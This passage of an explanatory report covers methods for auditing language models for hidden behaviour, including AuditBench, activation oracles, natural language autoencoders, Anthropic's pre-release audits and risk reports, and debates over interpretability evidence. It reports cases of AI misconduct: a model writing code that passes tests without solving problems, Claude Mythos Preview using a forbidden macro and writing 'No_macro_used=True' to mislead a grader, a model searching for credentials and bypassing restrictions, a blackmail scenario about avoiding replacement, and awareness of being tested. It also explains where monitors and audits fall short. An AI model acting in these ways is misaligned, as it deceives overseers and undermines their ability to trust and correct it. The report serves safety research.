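| Training for the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 point |
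| Conversations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

The first row averages tools with very different results. Steering towards honesty was 11 points worse than chat alone in this group, which implies that the other four tools averaged about 51%. The strongest tools were activation oracles and the second kind of steering, which pushes the model towards the state it is in when someone writes a confession as if the model had said it. Each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

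SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four groups, but they helped in individual cases. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the user brings up specific legislation. On a model trained on documents, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. The SAE helped because entries about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. But activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and two of the tools that don't use the model's internals raised it to 15.

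No internals-based tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers, but user sampling with generated prompts revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. The internals-based tools probably failed because the SAE, the logit lens and the oracle read activations only from 50 fixed, general prompts. If none of those prompts evoked Anthropic, the activations would show little sign of the favouritism. User sampling avoided this problem because the model itself wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

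Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, and the agent always has to make ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. A failed search is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour, since even with the best tool the agent did not find the right answer in 42% of audits.

### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can produce good evidence and still not improve the audit. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap and traces it to three causes.

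Agents underused some tools and used others badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the start of the model's response, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

Noisy evidence can also draw an agent away from a search that was going well. Steering the model towards honesty distracted agents the most. The steering direction came from a single pair of answers, one honest and one dishonest, and models steered along it often confessed to misconduct they had never learned, which the agent then pursued. A similar problem arose with Petri, an automated tester whose transcripts mostly cover dramatic sabotage scenarios. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from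 Petri, such as self-preservation.

The remaining cause is that recognising evidence for a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer. For example, one model writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE returned an entry for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the model's actual behaviour. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked for solutions that pass the tests without solving the problem.

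When researchers who already know a model's secret point to a feature that reveals it, they show that the evidence exists. But an auditor also has to pick that feature out from everything else the tool returns and work out what it means.

This also makes it hard to attribute a low score to interpretability itself. In the programming case, the tool worked and the agent failed, so a more capable agent might do better with the same SAE. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and *AuditBench* suggests the gap may narrow as agents improve. But a better agent would have got no further with the Anthropic researchers' readings, because those came from the wrong prompts.

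The comparison between the two kinds of tool wasn't quite even either. The agent could give the prompt-writing model a hint about what to explore, but the SAE and the oracle returned the same prepared analysis of 50 prompts whatever the agent had learned. A human auditor would run the SAE on the most suspicious conversation found so far. *AuditBench* therefore shows that prepared summaries of activations add little for this agent. We don't yet know how much the agent would gain from choosing which activations to analyse.

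### Tools that describe activations in words

An auditor has to interpret an SAE's entries, whereas an activation oracle answers questions in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to examine. The question to the oracle contains placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, they add an activation v from the audited model to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

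h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle's training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle uses activations recorded during a conversation to answer questions about a system prompt. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The rest need no labels, because the oracle only has to predict the words before or after the passage that produced the activations.

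None of the oracles' training activations came from a fine-tuned model, but the oracles could still extract some information that fine-tuning had added. The oracle identified the Taboo models' secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used model internals. For models that follow an encoded instruction without revealing it, the figures were 59% and 52%. Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. From that alone, it could often describe the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice, to an investigating agent, though it did no better than an older method that needed tuning for each model.

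The oracle can appear more capable than it is by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that text, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this confound text inversion and lists it as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. It would defeat the purpose of an audit, because an oracle that only reconstructs a model's denial has no more information than the user who reads it.

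Karvonen and colleagues tested for it by fine-tuning models on facts about 100 invented people. They then recorded activations from a prompt containing only a person's name and asked the oracle for a fact that wasn't in the prompt, such as that person's favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% on the open-weight models, where an untrained oracle scored 5%, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle can therefore extract some information that isn't in the text, but most of its answers were wrong, and it doesn't indicate which ones. It wasn't trained to express uncertainty and will usually answer even when it has little evidence.

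Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Natural language autoencoders avoid this restriction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the audited model together. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

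‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. An SAE has the same aim but passes the activation through a list of numbers, while here it has to pass through a few paragraphs of English. The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a better reconstruction.

Starting from unmodified copies gave nonsense, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser to reproduce Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. This step alone explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the full training raised that to 60–80%. It also means that the verbaliser starts out as a summariser of text, which an auditor doesn't need.

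Agents that used the tool to investigate the reward-model objective from the 2025 game found the root of the problem more often than agents with other tools. They could also do so without access to the documents that had taught the model its objective, and the autoencoder had not been trained on those documents either. This removes the main doubt about the SAE in the original game.

### How to tell whether a description is true

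Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not the descriptions are true. Some contain made-up details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

An auditor can check a description's claims about the text by reading the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 do this systematically and found that claims about the general theme were right more often than names or supposed quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

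An audit needs claims about what the model believes, and no text can confirm them. The researchers had no record of whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so they changed things that should affect that belief. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic, and steered the model's awareness of being tested. Mentions of testing in the descriptions rose and fell as expected, even in transcripts where the model itself hardly ever brought it up. Only 2 of 50 real coding sessions triggered the measure, and both were conversations about designing tests.

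The first two comparisons change the text as well as the model's belief, so a verbaliser that recognised the style of a safety test would give the same results whatever the audited model believed. Steering keeps the text fixed, but the verbaliser may partly be describing the direction the researchers added.

Editing a description gives stronger evidence. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewards even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the last token of the formula, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often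 than when a random change of this kind was added. The edit did not specify which number to write, so the description had captured something that the model used in choosing.

The same method was less reliable on a poem, where changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the plan for a rhyme worked only about half the time. It also tests only one sentence in one context. For deception, Hollinsworth and colleagues came closest to a test against known answers. Their oracle ranked lies about a hidden goal above honest denials in eight fine-tuned models. Text inversion can't easily explain that result, because the oracle was given activations from denials with the reasoning removed. Natural language autoencoders would need a similar test before an auditor could treat "the model is concealing its goal" as a finding.

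### Audits of deployed models

Anthropic has used these tools on models before releasing them. Three of the cases Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe are relevant to deception, and the models' internals play a different role in each.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the auditors had rigged. The tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict, which could have been a deliberate misreport. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The auditors concluded from this that the model had worked out 491 in advance and noticed the discrepancy as it wrote, but had not planned to mislead anyone. A separate analysis of SAE features also found that the model's earlier answer outweighed the tool's result.

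In another case, the model's internals supported the conclusion that it was being deceptive. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. According to the descriptions of its internals, the model was reasoning about a grader and regarded the line as a way to mislead it, but none of this appeared in its written output. The false statement was already visible in the script, so the internals added evidence of a motive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the Mythos Preview system card, likewise reports that features linked to concealment and strategic manipulation were active while the model searched for credentials and bypassed restrictions. That evidence depends on the features' labels, which are a poor guide to what a feature does.

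The last case tested whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The model declined, and its reasoning showed no suspicion, but the descriptions included the thought that the scenario felt "designed to manipulate me". If that description is accurate, the good behaviour is weaker evidence about real use than the transcript alone suggested.

In its risk reports, Anthropic has to turn such findings into a claim about the whole model. A February 2026 report gives several reasons to think the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment, including exploratory interpretability work, tests of the model's ability to sabotage, and exercises with model organisms. So the interpretability work there mainly supports the behavioural tests.

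Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes the larger claim that unknown, severe misalignment across all contexts is "very unlikely" in its models. It bases this claim on four arguments, which concern experience with earlier models, attempts to produce misalignment on purpose, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify a stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons. A misaligned model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could pass the assessment, and if earlier models did the same, experience with them would be misleading too. The report lists undetected awareness of being tested among its limitations.

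Anthropic treats misalignment that appears only in some contexts separately, and claims that the expected harm from it is low, not that it is absent. This division is sensible because the Bird Labs model's goal is easily hidden from an auditor in the wrong role. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, notes that the company's overall rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

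In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, published an outside opinion, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models can do, and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

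That judgement resembles the distinction between the weak hope and the strong one. The evidence was good enough to make a best guess about risk, but not to claim absence. If the case for low risk depends on the model's limited capability, it also has to be made again for each more capable model.

The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't run a probe or an oracle themselves. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. An outsider in this position can judge whether the evidence supports the claim, but has to trust the readings of the model's internals.

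### Does the evidence have to end in behaviour?

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that even if a developer's own detector found something, a reading from internals alone would be unlikely to prompt a strong response, such as withdrawing the model. Its example is a deception probe that fires more when the model gets a fake chance to escape, or when someone asks about its work on AI safety. Specialists might find this alarming, but the people who decide whether to withdraw a profitable model would have to trust a method they can't check. According to the essay, they would probably refuse even if theory and experiments strongly supported the method. It concludes that the evidence must ultimately show the model doing something that many people can see is bad.

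The argument is about whether the reading would persuade people, and doesn't imply that the reading is wrong. It also allows that evidence from activations and behaviour together might convince them, if auditors could read malign reasoning in the activations and that reasoning predicted what the model went on to do.

The main reply, from the same essay, is that internals can show auditors where to look. A suspicious probe reading could lead them to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, and they could then present that behaviour without mentioning the probe. The successful cases went this way. In *AuditBench*, the SAE entries about regulation only prompted the agent to ask about policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. When an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to messages in English, the descriptions showed it fixated on the idea that the user was really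 a Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found examples that anyone can check without understanding autoencoders, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

Auditors who follow this route have to show that they didn't search too hard, because with enough effort it may be possible to find an input that makes any model look misaligned. As one safeguard, they could run the same search on a model nobody suspects and report both results.

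Internals can also help explain behaviour that has already been discovered. If a model undermines a piece of safety research, people will disagree about whether it did so by mistake. The macro case shows how a reading of the model's internals might support one side. Redwood Research thinks such readings might provide minor or moderate evidence for one interpretation, but are unlikely to be the main evidence for it.

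Staff who believe the detector can take some steps without convincing many others, such as watching the model more closely or giving it less access. They can also test whether a new training method removes the signal, although the model might learn to hide the signal and keep the behaviour. A developer could also commit in advance to a rule like Grosse's, under which a few activations of a high-concern feature are enough to withdraw a model. The developer would then debate whether to trust the feature before any decision depended on the answer, but would still have to follow the rule when the feature activated on a transcript that looked innocent.

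The reply fails when people cannot recognise any bad behaviour. A very capable model might take an action whose harm nobody can understand, even after an explanation. A cautious model might do nothing wrong on any input that auditors can think of. Evidence from internals would be most valuable in these two cases, because the outputs give no warning. But Redwood Research's argument implies that this evidence would also persuade the fewest people in these cases.
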